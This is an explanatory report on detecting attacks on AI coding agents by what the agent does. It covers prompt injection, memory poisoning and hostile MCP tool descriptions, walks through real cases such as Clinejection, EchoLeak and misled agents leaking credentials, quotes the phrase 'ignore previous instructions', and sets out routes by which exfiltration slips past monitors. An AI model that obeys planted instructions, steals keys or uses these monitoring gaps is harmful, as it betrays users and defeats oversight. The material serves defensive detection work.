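# Detecting attacks on AI agents by what the agent does, not by how it was attacked

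## Agents, attacks on them, and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. Companies use agents to write code, sort bug reports, search documents and answer mail. A coding agent typically has all the access rights of the person who started it. An attacker who can place text where the model will read it may therefore get the agent to copy passwords, install software or send out files, without first breaking into the machine.

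Defenders can try to detect such an attack by looking for hostile instructions in the text that reaches the model, or by watching the machine and raising an alarm when the agent does something it should not, whatever led it to do so. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, argue for watching the machine. They work for Sysdig, which sells detection rules of this kind, so their case needs checking against evidence from other sources. Judging their case requires knowing how an agent works, how attackers mislead it and what traces it leaves.

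### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The other major coding agents work in much the same way. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, any standing instructions from the user or the project, a description of the working folder and finally the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The model cannot open a file or start a program by itself, so the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

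In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds three items to the prompt: the model's reasoning before the call, the call itself and its output, the README's text. The model then processes these items along with everything already in the prompt. This accumulated text is the agent's context. An agent may make hundreds of such calls before it answers the user.

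The agent's context combines text from different sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts this text by how far it can be trusted. Developers and users write the prompts, which most designs treat as trusted. Tool output is untrusted because the agent does not control the files and web pages it comes from. Documents retrieved from a database fall somewhere in between. All of this text forms one sequence, and only textual markers separate the parts.

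Programmers have largely fixed a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, a malicious visitor can type in a command of their own. The fix is to send the database the command and the input separately, so that it never executes the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that computation separates instructions from data.

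Developers try to make models distinguish between parts of the prompt. Codex labels every item in the prompt with a role, and system and developer messages rank above the user's. David C regards such measures as additions to a technology that does not itself make this distinction, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate the problem. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file. Wang and colleagues point out that real tasks often require an agent to follow a configuration file or act on what it discovers along the way, and that many defences score well in tests only because the tests leave out such tasks.

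### The Model Context Protocol

Much of the outside text now arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the host is the application that runs the model. A client inside the host connects to a server, which offers tools and may run on the same machine or remotely. When the client asks for a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The host copies these definitions into the prompt. In Bolin's listing, for example, the definition of a weather tool from an MCP server appears alongside that of Codex's own shell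 tool. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the call to the server, and the result goes into the context.

Whoever runs the server can write into the context through both a tool's description and its result, and the description is there before the model calls anything. The server can also change its list of tools later. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires client developers to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional statements about its behaviour, unless they trust the server. These rules are for client developers, and the protocol cannot guarantee that a tool's description is true. Codex's own sandbox, which limits file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex; Bolin notes that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

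Users also combine tools from different servers. One server may supply private data and another may provide a way to send data out. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations concludes that the risk is a property of the whole session rather than of any single server.

### Three attack vectors

An attack vector is the route by which an attacker gets the agent to misbehave. For coding agents, Hernández and Lo Prete name prompt injection, context poisoning and the exploitation of MCP servers. The last is the most common form of tool exploitation.

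In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Some researchers use a separate name when the attacker is the user, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term whether the attacker is the user or a third party. The third-party cases are the ones that matter for protecting a user. Khan's *Clinejection* showed that between December 2025 and February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could mislead the agent that sorted incoming issues for the coding tool Cline, and then steal the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), eight days after Khan disclosed the flaw, an unknown actor used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another agent on the machine of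 every developer who updated during an eight-hour window.

Context poisoning is the planting of hostile or false material in what an agent stores or retrieves, such as its memory or a document index. The material can stay there for weeks before taking effect in an unrelated session. Microsoft (2026) found companies placing "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that open an assistant with a ready-made prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were meant for marketing, and the count covers attempts whether or not they worked, but a hostile instruction could enter memory the same way.

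Tool exploitation is misuse of the agent's tools through a malicious server, a malicious tool description or a flaw in a tool. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool* describes an MCP tool that the firm Invariant Labs built with malicious instructions in its description. The description entered the agent's context and changed what the agent did. Because this was a demonstration by researchers, it is weaker evidence of what attackers do than the Cline case.

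The three kinds of attack overlap, and writers do not agree on their names. CyberScoop reported a flaw in the coding agent Cursor that let researchers take control of it with a Slack message that Cursor fetched through an MCP server. Prompt injection seems a better label for this than tool exploitation because, although a tool delivered the text, neither the server nor its description was hostile. Backslash's *Simulating a Context-Poisoning Vulnerable MCP Server* (2025) uses "context poisoning" for a case in which a harmless-looking web-scraping tool brings harmful text into the context, leading to data theft. By the definitions above, that is tool exploitation. In the memory attacks that Microsoft describes, an injected prompt adds the memory entries.

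### The failing-test example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the error and opens the source files. Its context also contains a passage that an attacker wrote, which presents two further steps as part of the job. The agent reads the file on the developer's machine that stores the keys to a cloud account, then contacts an internet host that neither the developer nor the company has ever dealt with.

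The passage can reach the agent from any one of three places. It can be in a project file, perhaps among the coding guidelines, that the agent reads when it starts work. It can be in a note that the agent saved to its memory during an earlier task and now recalls. Or it can be in the description of a tool from an MCP server that the developer connected last month for another purpose. The request, the two harmful steps and the loss are the same in all three cases.

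A real attack closely resembles the project-file version. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an instruction file that the firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Its author had disguised it as ordinary engineering guidelines to make Codex install a malicious package. In the firm's tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware, Codex installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers then wrote a file to make Anthropic's Claude Code redirect its traffic and expose the user's login token, and Claude followed it about half the time. The rates can't be used to rank the products, because they come from different attacks and Codex obeys such a file only in a folder it already trusts. But both results show that the ranking of roles in the prompt does not reliably protect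 agents.

Ordinary malware also collects credential files like the one in the example. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports on a campaign in November 2026 in which a shell script ran in more than 1,800 code repositories and sent secrets, including cloud credential files, to the attacker. The script used what it found to get into accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The report doesn't describe a misled agent, so it is relevant to the example only because it shows that attackers want these files and know how to use them.

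### Four kinds of record

A monitor can collect evidence of the failing-test attack at four places, and each kind of record has its own gaps.

Prompt text is everything that goes into the model and comes out of it. In the example, this record contains the attacker's passage as the content of a project file, a remembered note or part of a tool definition. David C advises developers to consider logging the full input and output, along with tool use and calls to other services. He recommends watching failed calls in particular, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

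A tool call is the agent's request to use a tool. The harness can log the tool's name, the arguments, an identifier and the output. For the credential file, the log might show a call to the shell tool with a command to print the file at a certain path.

System calls are requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A monitor on Linux can record them through eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the core of the operating system. Falco, the detection engine that Hernández and Lo Prete use, compares these events with a list of rules. Each record gives the process, the process that started it, and the file or address concerned, so an analyst can trace the opening of the credential file back to the agent. Even a short session can produce many records. In one that Hernández and Lo Prete captured,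 an agent went round its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw a single reply, while the monitor logged 64 program starts and several outgoing connections.

Network traffic shows which host names the machine looked up, which addresses it connected to, when, and how much data it sent. Encryption usually hides the content, unless the traffic passes through a company gateway that decrypts it. For MCP over the web, the July 2026 version of the protocol makes it easier for such a gateway to identify the tool being called, because it puts the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. In the example, the network record shows that the machine looked up the unknown host and connected to it.

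The prompt text clearly differs across the three versions, but the file read and the connection may look the same in the other records. The argument for rules about outcomes starts from this similarity.

### Rules, alerts and error counts

A detection rule is a condition that a program checks against records as they come in. When a record meets the condition, the program raises an alert for a person or another program to handle. An outcome rule has a condition that describes an effect on the system, such as "a process that the agent started opens a cloud credential file". An alert on harmless activity is a false positive. Precision is the share of a rule's alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that the rule catches.

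Take some invented figures. A company's agents complete 10,000 sessions in a month and attackers mislead the agent in 20 of them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 34 | 9,946 | 9,980 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is 16/20, or 80%. Precision is 16/50, or 32%, so about two alerts in three waste somebody's time. Yet the rule misfired on only 34 of 9,980 harmless sessions, about 0.34%. Precision comes out low because attacks are rare. With *r* for recall, *f* for the share of harmless sessions that set off the rule and *b* for the share of all sessions that are attacks,

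precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If attackers had misled the agent in 2 sessions instead of 20, the same rule with the same *r* and *f* would have a precision of about 4.5%. A rule's precision in a test where half the sessions are attacks is therefore a poor estimate of its precision in real use.

Recall is hard to measure because the company can investigate each of its 50 alerts but doesn't know about the 4 attacks that raised none. It can measure recall properly only by staging attacks itself. The unit of counting also matters, because the table counts sessions while a system-call monitor checks single events. An agent that starts 64 programs in ten seconds gives even a very accurate rule many chances to raise a false alert.

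## The argument for writing rules about outcomes

In all three versions of the failing-test example, the agent opens the same credential file and contacts the same host. Hernández and Lo Prete built their detection rules on this kind of similarity, saying that detection should be "anchored to the observable behavior, not to the attack vector that produced it". They argue that prompt injection, context poisoning and MCP exploitation may all end with an agent process reading a file it should not, so a rule that detects the read should keep working when attackers change their methods.

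A prompt injection takes effect inside the model, where a system-call monitor records nothing, but a misled agent still needs system calls to open files and start programs. Rules about outcomes can be applied to those calls without working out what the agent intends or sorting prompts into harmful and harmless.

The article appeared on the day Sysdig (2026) announced its detections for coding agents at RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Sysdig's paying customers receive the rules through a managed feed. Hernández and Lo Prete call the behaviours they chose high-confidence indicators and report tuning the rules on production workloads, but they give no counts of alerts, false positives or missed attacks. The article is therefore a good source for the principle but weak evidence that it works.

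### The four rules

The first rule detects the installation of a coding agent. It fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that looks like an agent's installation. This helps a company inventory its agents, since it has to know where they run before it can watch them. Sysdig gives the same reason for starting with this rule. But installing an agent is not normally the result of an attack on one, so the alert indicates a problem only if the company forbids agents on that machine.

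The second rule protects the folder where an agent keeps its settings, session data and access tokens. It fires when any process outside the agent's own family of processes reads or writes there, whatever that process does next. That makes it an outcome rule, although it guards against other programs rather than a misled agent. Hernández and Lo Prete explain why such tokens are valuable using the example of SesameOp, malware that hid its operators' commands in traffic to an OpenAI service. A stolen developer token gives an attacker a similar channel. An agent that has been tricked into changing its own settings does not trigger the rule, because it belongs to the permitted family.

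The third rule, which fires when an agent reads a sensitive file, fully matches the principle. *Agentic AI Tooling* (Magallon, 2026), another Sysdig article, gives a sample version for Falco. The rule covers processes running in a container (an isolated environment for a program) whose image name includes "ai-agent". It fires when such a process opens a file that is in the folders for Amazon cloud or SSH login keys, has a name ending in ".env", or has a path containing "credentials". If the agent in the failing-test example ran in such a container, the rule would fire in all three versions of the example as soon as the agent opened the cloud key. Magallon introduces the rule as a way to catch reads unrelated to the agent's task, but the condition doesn't check the task, so a developer who had asked the agent to repair the cloud settings would get the same alert.

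The fourth rule matches the text of the launch command against a list of known flags that switch off an agent's permission prompts or its sandbox. Elastic, another security vendor, publishes a similar rule, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, and classifies the behaviour as defence evasion. Such a rule raises an alert before the agent has done anything. But the flag is only one way to get an agent running without controls, which is the state that matters, and agent vendors supply it for legitimate automation. Hernández and Lo Prete describe the rule as a starting point and are still investigating agents that get around their controls by indirect means.

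So two of the four rules are outcome rules, and only the one on sensitive files covers what a misled agent does. None of the four is specifically for the other half of the failing-test attack, the connection to an unknown host. For data theft over the network, Hernández and Lo Prete rely on older Falco rules, which they expect to apply to agents unchanged.

All agent-specific rules also need a way to tell which processes belong to an agent. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both use JavaScript runtimes, but Claude Code is a bundled program built on Bun, while Gemini CLI runs under the machine's shared Node interpreter. Codex is a separate compiled program. Hernández and Lo Prete found no single test that identified all three, so they had to map each product's installation paths and parent processes. Someone has to keep these rules up to date with the agents, even if the rules don't depend on how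 an agent was attacked.

### Signatures, anomalies and specifications

Researchers were arguing about what a detection rule should describe long before there were language models. *STATL* (Eckmann, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2002) sets out the two main positions. A misuse detection system compares the stream of records with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures. It raises few false alarms but finds only the attacks that someone has described. An anomaly detection system builds a profile of normal activity and raises an alert on departures from it. It can find unknown attacks, but it produces many false positives and is difficult to train wherever normal activity keeps changing.

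Specification-based detection came from dissatisfaction with signatures. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* deals with programs that run with special rights and have often had flaws that let intruders take over a machine. A defender must know a flaw before writing a signature for it, and these flaws are hard to find. The paper instead proposes writing a security specification for each program and checking the program's recorded actions against it. This method overlaps with anomaly detection, because Eckmann and colleagues count specifications of intended behaviour among the inputs to anomaly detection.

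Like a signature, an outcome rule is a condition that a person writes and a program compares with records. A signature describes how the agent is attacked, while an outcome rule describes what the agent does. An outcome rule is also like a specification that contains only prohibitions. The table applies each method to the failing-test attack.

| Method | What the defender writes or collects | What would raise the alert | What it misses |
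|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A description of a known attack | The attacker's passage or host matches a known one | A passage and a host nobody has listed |
| Anomaly | A profile of past sessions | This agent has never opened the cloud key before | Attacks that resemble past work |
| Specification | What the agent may do | The key lies outside the permitted folders | Harm done within the permissions |
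| Outcome rule | A short list of forbidden effects | An agent process opens the cloud key | Effects nobody has listed |

Profiles and full specifications are both hard to write for agents, because a coding agent does whatever the prompt asks for, whereas a privileged Unix program does one job. Magallon concludes that ordinary behavioural baselines do not work for agents, because the same agent takes different steps each time it gets the same task and routinely runs shell commands, reads files and opens outgoing connections. He prefers a list of known-bad actions, together with tight limits on what an agent can reach. The two Sysdig articles partly disagree on this. Hernández and Lo Prete see the same difficulty, but they call behavioural profiling promising and end by advising defenders to learn what is normal for each agent and take deviations seriously, which is anomaly detection.

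State transition analysis is the closest precursor of the outcome rule. Porras (1993) proposed describing a break-in as a series of changes that take a computer from an initial state to a compromised one, and listing only the critical events the break-in needs to succeed. As Eckmann and colleagues explain, the method also translates different low-level records of similar actions into one type of action. Because the description leaves out whatever an attacker could do differently, it can catch variations of the break-in that nobody has seen before.

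Sysdig now applies this reasoning to agents, but an outcome rule usually reduces the description of an attack further, to a single event. State transition analysis keeps the order of events and the condition of the system between them, which helps when one event alone could be innocent. It was claimed to find unknown variations of an attack, or attacks that exploit similar mechanisms. The claim did not extend to attacks with a goal nobody has thought of, which outcome rules can't find either.

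### Five premises

Hernández and Lo Prete do not set their argument out in steps. To reach the conclusion that a few rules about outcomes will catch attacks by new vectors without burying the defender in false alarms, it needs five premises:

1. The attacker's goal needs an effect outside the model, such as a file read, a new process or a payment.
2. Many attack vectors lead to few such effects.
3. The rule matches the effect however the agent carries it out.
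4. The effect crosses an interface that the monitor records.
5. The record of the effect differs from the record of permitted work.

Recall depends on premises 1, 3 and 4, because an attack raises no alert if any of them is false for that attack. Precision depends on premise 5. Premise 2 determines how many rules defenders have to write and how often they have to add more. If every new injection technique produced a new kind of effect, writing rules about effects would be no better than writing rules about techniques. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about attackers and can be examined without choosing a particular monitor or rule.

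### Attacks that need no outside effect

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as an effect. Any reply from an agent ends up on a screen or in a file, so if delivering the reply counts, premise 1 holds for every attack and doesn't help detect any of them. The argument needs a narrower definition, in which an effect is something the agent does on a system apart from giving its answer. Some attacks have no effect in this sense.

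False advice is the simplest case. The companies that Microsoft caught planting prompts in assistants' memories wanted the assistant to recommend them. An attacker could use the same method to have an assistant recommend a fraudulent supplier or a malicious software package. The agent writes an ordinary paragraph, and the user acts on it. The payment or installation then happens in the user's own browser or terminal, perhaps days later and on another machine, so a rule about agent processes does not match it.

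Some agents only deliver a verdict, so an attacker who targets them wants to control the text of the reply. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a hidden prompt addressed to AI systems that review advertisements. The prompt presents the advertisement as already checked by a compliance team and repeats the word "approved". Another page contains instructions for hiring software to label the page's author extremely qualified. A reviewing agent that obeyed would not open any unusual file or contact any unusual host. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on an ad checker in real use, so this is evidence only of what attackers want.

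Subtly flawed code is harder to classify. Suppose the attacker's passage leads the agent to fix the failing test by weakening a login check so that one particular value always gets through. The agent writes to a source file that the developer asked it to edit. A monitor will record this effect outside the model, but the harm lies in the content of the change. The process, the path and the type of event are the same as in a legitimate fix. Read literally, premise 1 holds in this case and premise 5 fails, though it makes little difference to the defender which one fails.

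In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made one of the first large-scale counts of such attacks. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and checked the matches by a partly manual procedure. This left 15,387 instructions addressed to language models. The table shows their main objectives. The rows overlap because one instruction can have several objectives.

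| Objective | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a disruptive command | 157 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Only the last two rows look like attacks that must affect a system to succeed. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were requests for the model's general instructions, which it could print in its reply. That leaves about 1% of the total. Adding the 598 traps that tell an automated visitor to contact an outside address, or to reveal itself in a similar way, brings the share to about 5%, though the people who set those traps are defending their sites.

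This does not refute premise 1. Most of the instructions target crawlers and search tools, which can do little except produce text. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed an instruction file written as ordinary engineering guidelines, like the one that made Codex install a malicious package. The count also includes planted instructions whether or not any model obeyed them. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models read plain text.

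Premise 1 is plausible for theft, destruction and the spread of malware, which are the main worries with an agent that has a shell. The Cline attacker, for example, wanted publishing credentials and then installed software on developers' machines, and goals of that kind need an effect beyond the agent's reply. The premise fits agents that advise, rank or approve poorly, and not all the attacks it leaves out are trivial. Unit 42 puts an attempt to get a scam past an AI reviewer in the same severity class as an attempt to make an agent send $5,000 to a stranger, although only the payment needs an effect beyond the reply.

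### Where the effect lands

Premise 2 is likely to hold because, once the model has accepted an instruction, the attacker has only the agent's tools to work with, however the instruction was phrased or hidden. On a developer's machine, those tools have fairly few uses for an attacker: reading secrets, running programs, changing files and sending data out. In one case that Hernández and Lo Prete cite, a malicious MCP server caused Cursor to run a disguised shell command, which sent credentials from Cursor's own configuration file to the attacker. The vector was new, but anyone who hunts ordinary malware would have recognized the process start, the file read and the outgoing connection.

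Hernández and Lo Prete's other main case, the attack on Slack AI, fits badly with their claim that each attack they cite ends in process starts, file reads or connections that their rules can detect. Slack AI is the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack, and instructions in a message led to the leak of credentials. According to their own appendix, the credentials leaked through the display of a deceptive link. Putting a secret into a web address requires only text. Whoever opens the link sends the secret from a browser, and no agent process on that person's machine has read a file or started a program. Neither case tests the published rules directly, since those cover Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex.

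Magallon describes two more attacks whose effects appeared in unexpected places. In EchoLeak, which the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, a crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data to an attacker's server. The data left when software displayed formatted text from the assistant, and it passed through a domain that Microsoft had approved. A month later, the firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a Cursor agent connected to Supabase, a database service. Instructions in a customer's support ticket led the agent to query private tables and post access tokens in a message to the same support channel. Based on the published descriptions of Sysdig's four rules, none would have fired, even on an agent they covered.

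The vector can influence where an attack's effects occur, most clearly when it is a hostile tool server. Magallon gives the example of a weather tool whose description contains an instruction to read the user's SSH key and pass it to the server. The failing-test attack could be delivered the same way. When the passage is in a project file, the agent reads the cloud key and then connects to an unknown host. When the passage is in the description of a remote tool, the agent can read the key and put it into the arguments of a normal call to that tool, so the key leaves over a connection that the developer set up last month. The file read happens on the developer's machine in both versions, so a rule about credential files has the same chance of catching either, but a rule about unknown hosts works only in the first.

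If the attacker wants something the agent has already read, such as the company's source code, there isn't even an unusual file read to detect. The agent passes the code to the server as an argument, and the server's owner copies or sells it on a machine the victim will never see. A hostile server on the developer's own computer may have the developer's full rights, in which case it can open the key without the model's help. A rule about agents will then fire only if its author counted tool servers as part of the agent.

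Magallon would presumably answer that every agent action ultimately produces system calls, file operations or network connections. That is true of all these attacks, since some computer ran the database query and some computer received the key. But the victim may have no monitor on the computer involved, and describing the effect in terms of files and processes may not distinguish the attack from the tool's normal use.

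Premise 2 is easier to defend if it claims only that, for an agent with a given set of tools, many vectors lead to few effects. Connecting the agent to a database adds harmful effects such as reading another customer's table, and connecting it to a support system adds posting secrets in a ticket. The list of outcomes therefore grows with the tools, not with the attackers' inventiveness. This still favors the defender, because the company usually chooses which tools to connect but cannot control how an attacker words a prompt. However, a company whose employees connect dozens of MCP servers will need more than four rules about files and processes.

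### An illustrative recall figure

Because premises 1, 3 and 4 must all hold for an alert to follow, small gaps add up. Write *e* for the share of attacks that need an effect outside the model, *i* for the share of those effects that cross an interface the monitor records, and *m* for the share of those recorded effects that a rule matches. Then

recall = *e* × *i* × *m*.

With invented shares of 90%, 80% and 95%, recall is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%. Nearly a third of attacks therefore raise no alert, although none of the three shares looks low by itself.

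Each share after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so the 95% is the share of recorded effects that the rules catch. A vendor who tests rules by replaying recorded attacks measures only this number, and would be wrong to quote it as recall. In the example, perfect rules would raise recall only from 68% to 72%, while a monitor that recorded every effect would raise it to about 86%. Even with both improvements, recall could not exceed 90%, because the other 10% of attacks need no effect.

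The share of effects that the monitor records can also differ by attack vector. For example, attackers might use only planted project files and hostile remote tool servers, and the monitor might record a much smaller share of the effects the servers cause.

| Attack vector | Needs an effect | Crosses a recorded interface | Rule matches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project file | 90% | 90% | 95% | 77% |
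| Remote tool server | 90% | 40% | 95% | 34% |

If 80% of attacks come through project files and 20% through servers, overall recall is the same 68% as before. If attackers notice the difference and reverse the proportions, recall falls to about 43%. The rules never refer to the vector, but the share of attacks they catch can still depend on it. A recall figure from a test therefore applies only to the mix of vectors in that test.

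## Which observables an attacker cannot easily avoid

An outcome rule must name something a computer records. In the recall formula, *m* is the share of recorded effects that a rule matches, and premise 3 is that *m* stays high however the agent carries out the attack. This is true only if every way of carrying out the attack produces the observable that the rule names. A rule that names one command for reading a file will miss the other ways of reading it, although its author may think of it as a rule about reading files. Security engineers began ranking observables by how hard they are to avoid long before coding agents existed, and most of that ranking applies to agents too.

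### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to a unit of the Chinese army. The appendices listed many internet domains the group used and gave technical details of more than 40 of its tools. Defenders mostly discussed the domains. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) argues that the domains were the less useful part, because a group can replace a domain much more easily than it can change how it works. The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can detect and block them, from least to most.

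| Indicator | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|
| File hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents | Change one bit of the file |
| IP address | Switch to another address |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to spread |
| Trace left by a tool, such as an odd label in its web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and alter it |
| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
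| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |

A file hash is the most precise indicator in the table, since two different files almost never share one, but it is also the easiest to avoid. Bianco bases the ranking on experience and does not measure how hard each change is for an attacker.

The table shows how hard it is for human attackers who bring their own software to avoid each observable. A misled coding agent mostly uses programs already on the developer's machine, and the model can write a new command or short program whenever it needs one. Magallon observes that an agent takes different steps each time it gets the same task, so a rule tied to one command may miss an attack even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule. Observables in the middle of the pyramid are therefore probably less reliable for detecting attacks on agents than Bianco's ranking suggests.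 Those at the top are less affected, because a program the model has just written still has to open a file to read it.

### Scoring a rule

"Tactics, techniques and procedures" is too broad a category to score a rule with. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines a tactic as an attacker's aim (such as stealing credentials), a technique as a general way of achieving it, and a procedure as one concrete instance of a technique. In 2023, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) turned the pyramid into a method that scores rules on five levels of robustness, the effort an attacker needs to avoid triggering a rule.

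| Level | The observable depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is trivial to change | A file's name or hash |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | The options that only this tool accepts |
| 3 | A tool that was already on the machine | The options of a built-in program |
| 4 | Some implementations of the technique | An event that most of them produce |
| 5 | The technique itself | A change that none of them can avoid |

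A letter after the number shows where the record comes from. "A" stands for applications and the code libraries they use, "U" for the part of the operating system that ordinary programs run in, and "K" for the kernel, the operating system's core. Kernel records are the hardest to avoid, because a program can sometimes skip the upper layers and call the kernel directly.

CTID demonstrates the scoring on a rule for AdFind, a tool that attackers use to list the accounts and computers in a company's network. The rule fires when a program's file name ends in "adfind.exe" and its command contains one of several options specific to AdFind. Avoiding the options would mean changing the tool's source code, so they belong at level 2. But anyone can rename a file, which puts the name at level 1. Since the rule requires both conditions, an attacker only has to avoid one of them, and the whole rule gets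 the lower score:

robustness(*A* and *B*) = min(robustness(*A*), robustness(*B*)).

The rule therefore scores 1U. CTID raises the score to 2U by matching on the original name stored inside the program instead of the file name. An attacker can change that stored name only by rebuilding or editing the program.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) rates network records on a separate scale. It divides them into the header, which contains what the network protocol needs, and the payload, which contains the message. It rates header records as more robust because an attacker can disguise a payload.

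The levels give only an order, so a rule at level 4 is not necessarily twice as hard to avoid as one at level 2. The first version of CTID's method covered only Windows and assumed that nobody tampers with the records. The published scores don't cover agents on Linux, so a defender there can use only the method's reasoning.

### The scheduled-task example

Windows can run a program at a set time or whenever the machine starts. Attackers use these scheduled tasks to keep their software running, and administrators use them for routine maintenance. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* looks for an observable that appears no matter how someone creates a task. The table compares two observables from the guide with a simpler rule that matches the name of the command-line tool.

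| Way of creating the task | Command text contains "schtasks" | Windows event 4698 | Two registry keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command-line tool schtasks.exe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A PowerShell command | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Task Scheduler window | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct change to the registry | No | No | Yes |

Windows keeps its settings in a database called the registry. All four cases add entries to two of its keys, Tasks and Tree. CTID scores a rule on these keys 5K because the observable is core to the technique and the record comes from the kernel. Event 4698, which Windows logs when someone creates a task, appears in three of the four cases and scores 4A.

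CTID calls a set of observables a spanning set if at least one of them appears whichever implementation the attacker uses. If *O*(*i*) is the set of observables that implementation *i* produces, then a set *S* spans the technique when

*S* ∩ *O*(*i*) ≠ ∅ for every implementation *i*.

By this definition, a defender could also build a spanning set from weak parts, such as event 4698 and a particular command that changes the registry. That set would cover the four rows only as long as everyone who edits the registry uses that command. The two keys are a better choice because Windows stores its tasks there, so a fifth way of creating a task would probably change them as well. But legitimate tasks change them too, so a rule on the keys alone would raise many false alarms.

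### Implementation coverage

Security teams often use a chart with a coloured box for each ATT&CK technique to show which techniques they can detect. A single rule may turn a box green, even if it catches only one way of using the technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting implementations, defined as behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the team has 2/8 implementation coverage. In the scheduled-task table, the rule on command text has 1/4 coverage, the event 3/4 and the registry keys 4/4.

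The denominator depends on who compiles the list. CTID built its catalogue by using a language model to sort the examples in ATT&CK and the small attack tests in Atomic Red Team, a public collection, into implementations. A score of 8/8 therefore means that the rules detect every implementation in the catalogue, and adding one that they miss would lower the score without any change to the rules. Dividing the list more finely would also change the fractions above, for instance by adding a separate row for creating a task from an XML file, which Feffer mentions.

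Implementation coverage is not the same as *m*, because attackers don't use all implementations equally often. If *p*ᵢ is the share of recorded attacks that use implementation *i*, and *d*ᵢ is 1 when a rule detects that implementation and 0 when it doesn't, then

*m* = Σ *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Suppose 70% of attacks use the two implementations the team detects. Then *m* is 70%, although implementation coverage is 25%. If attackers switch to the other six, *m* falls to zero and coverage stays at 25%. With agents, the shares could change without attackers deciding to change anything. For example, a new version of a model may tend to read files with the harness's file-reading tool instead of a shell command, and a rule that matched most attacks last month would then match few.

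### Reading the credential file

In the failing-test example, the agent reads the file that stores the keys to the developer's cloud account. One possible rule matches the text of a shell command that prints this file. Another matches the operating system's record that an agent process opened it. The table applies both rules to different ways the agent might get the keys.

| How the agent gets the key | Rule on command text | Rule on opening the file |
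|---|---|---|
| Prints the file with the expected shell command | Alert | Alert |
| Uses the harness's own file-reading tool | No alert | Alert |
| Writes and runs a short program that reads the file | No alert | Alert |
| Searches a whole folder and gets the key among the results | No alert | Alert |
| Requests a temporary key from the cloud provider's metadata service | No alert | No alert |
| Reads the key in the output of the failing test | No alert | No alert |

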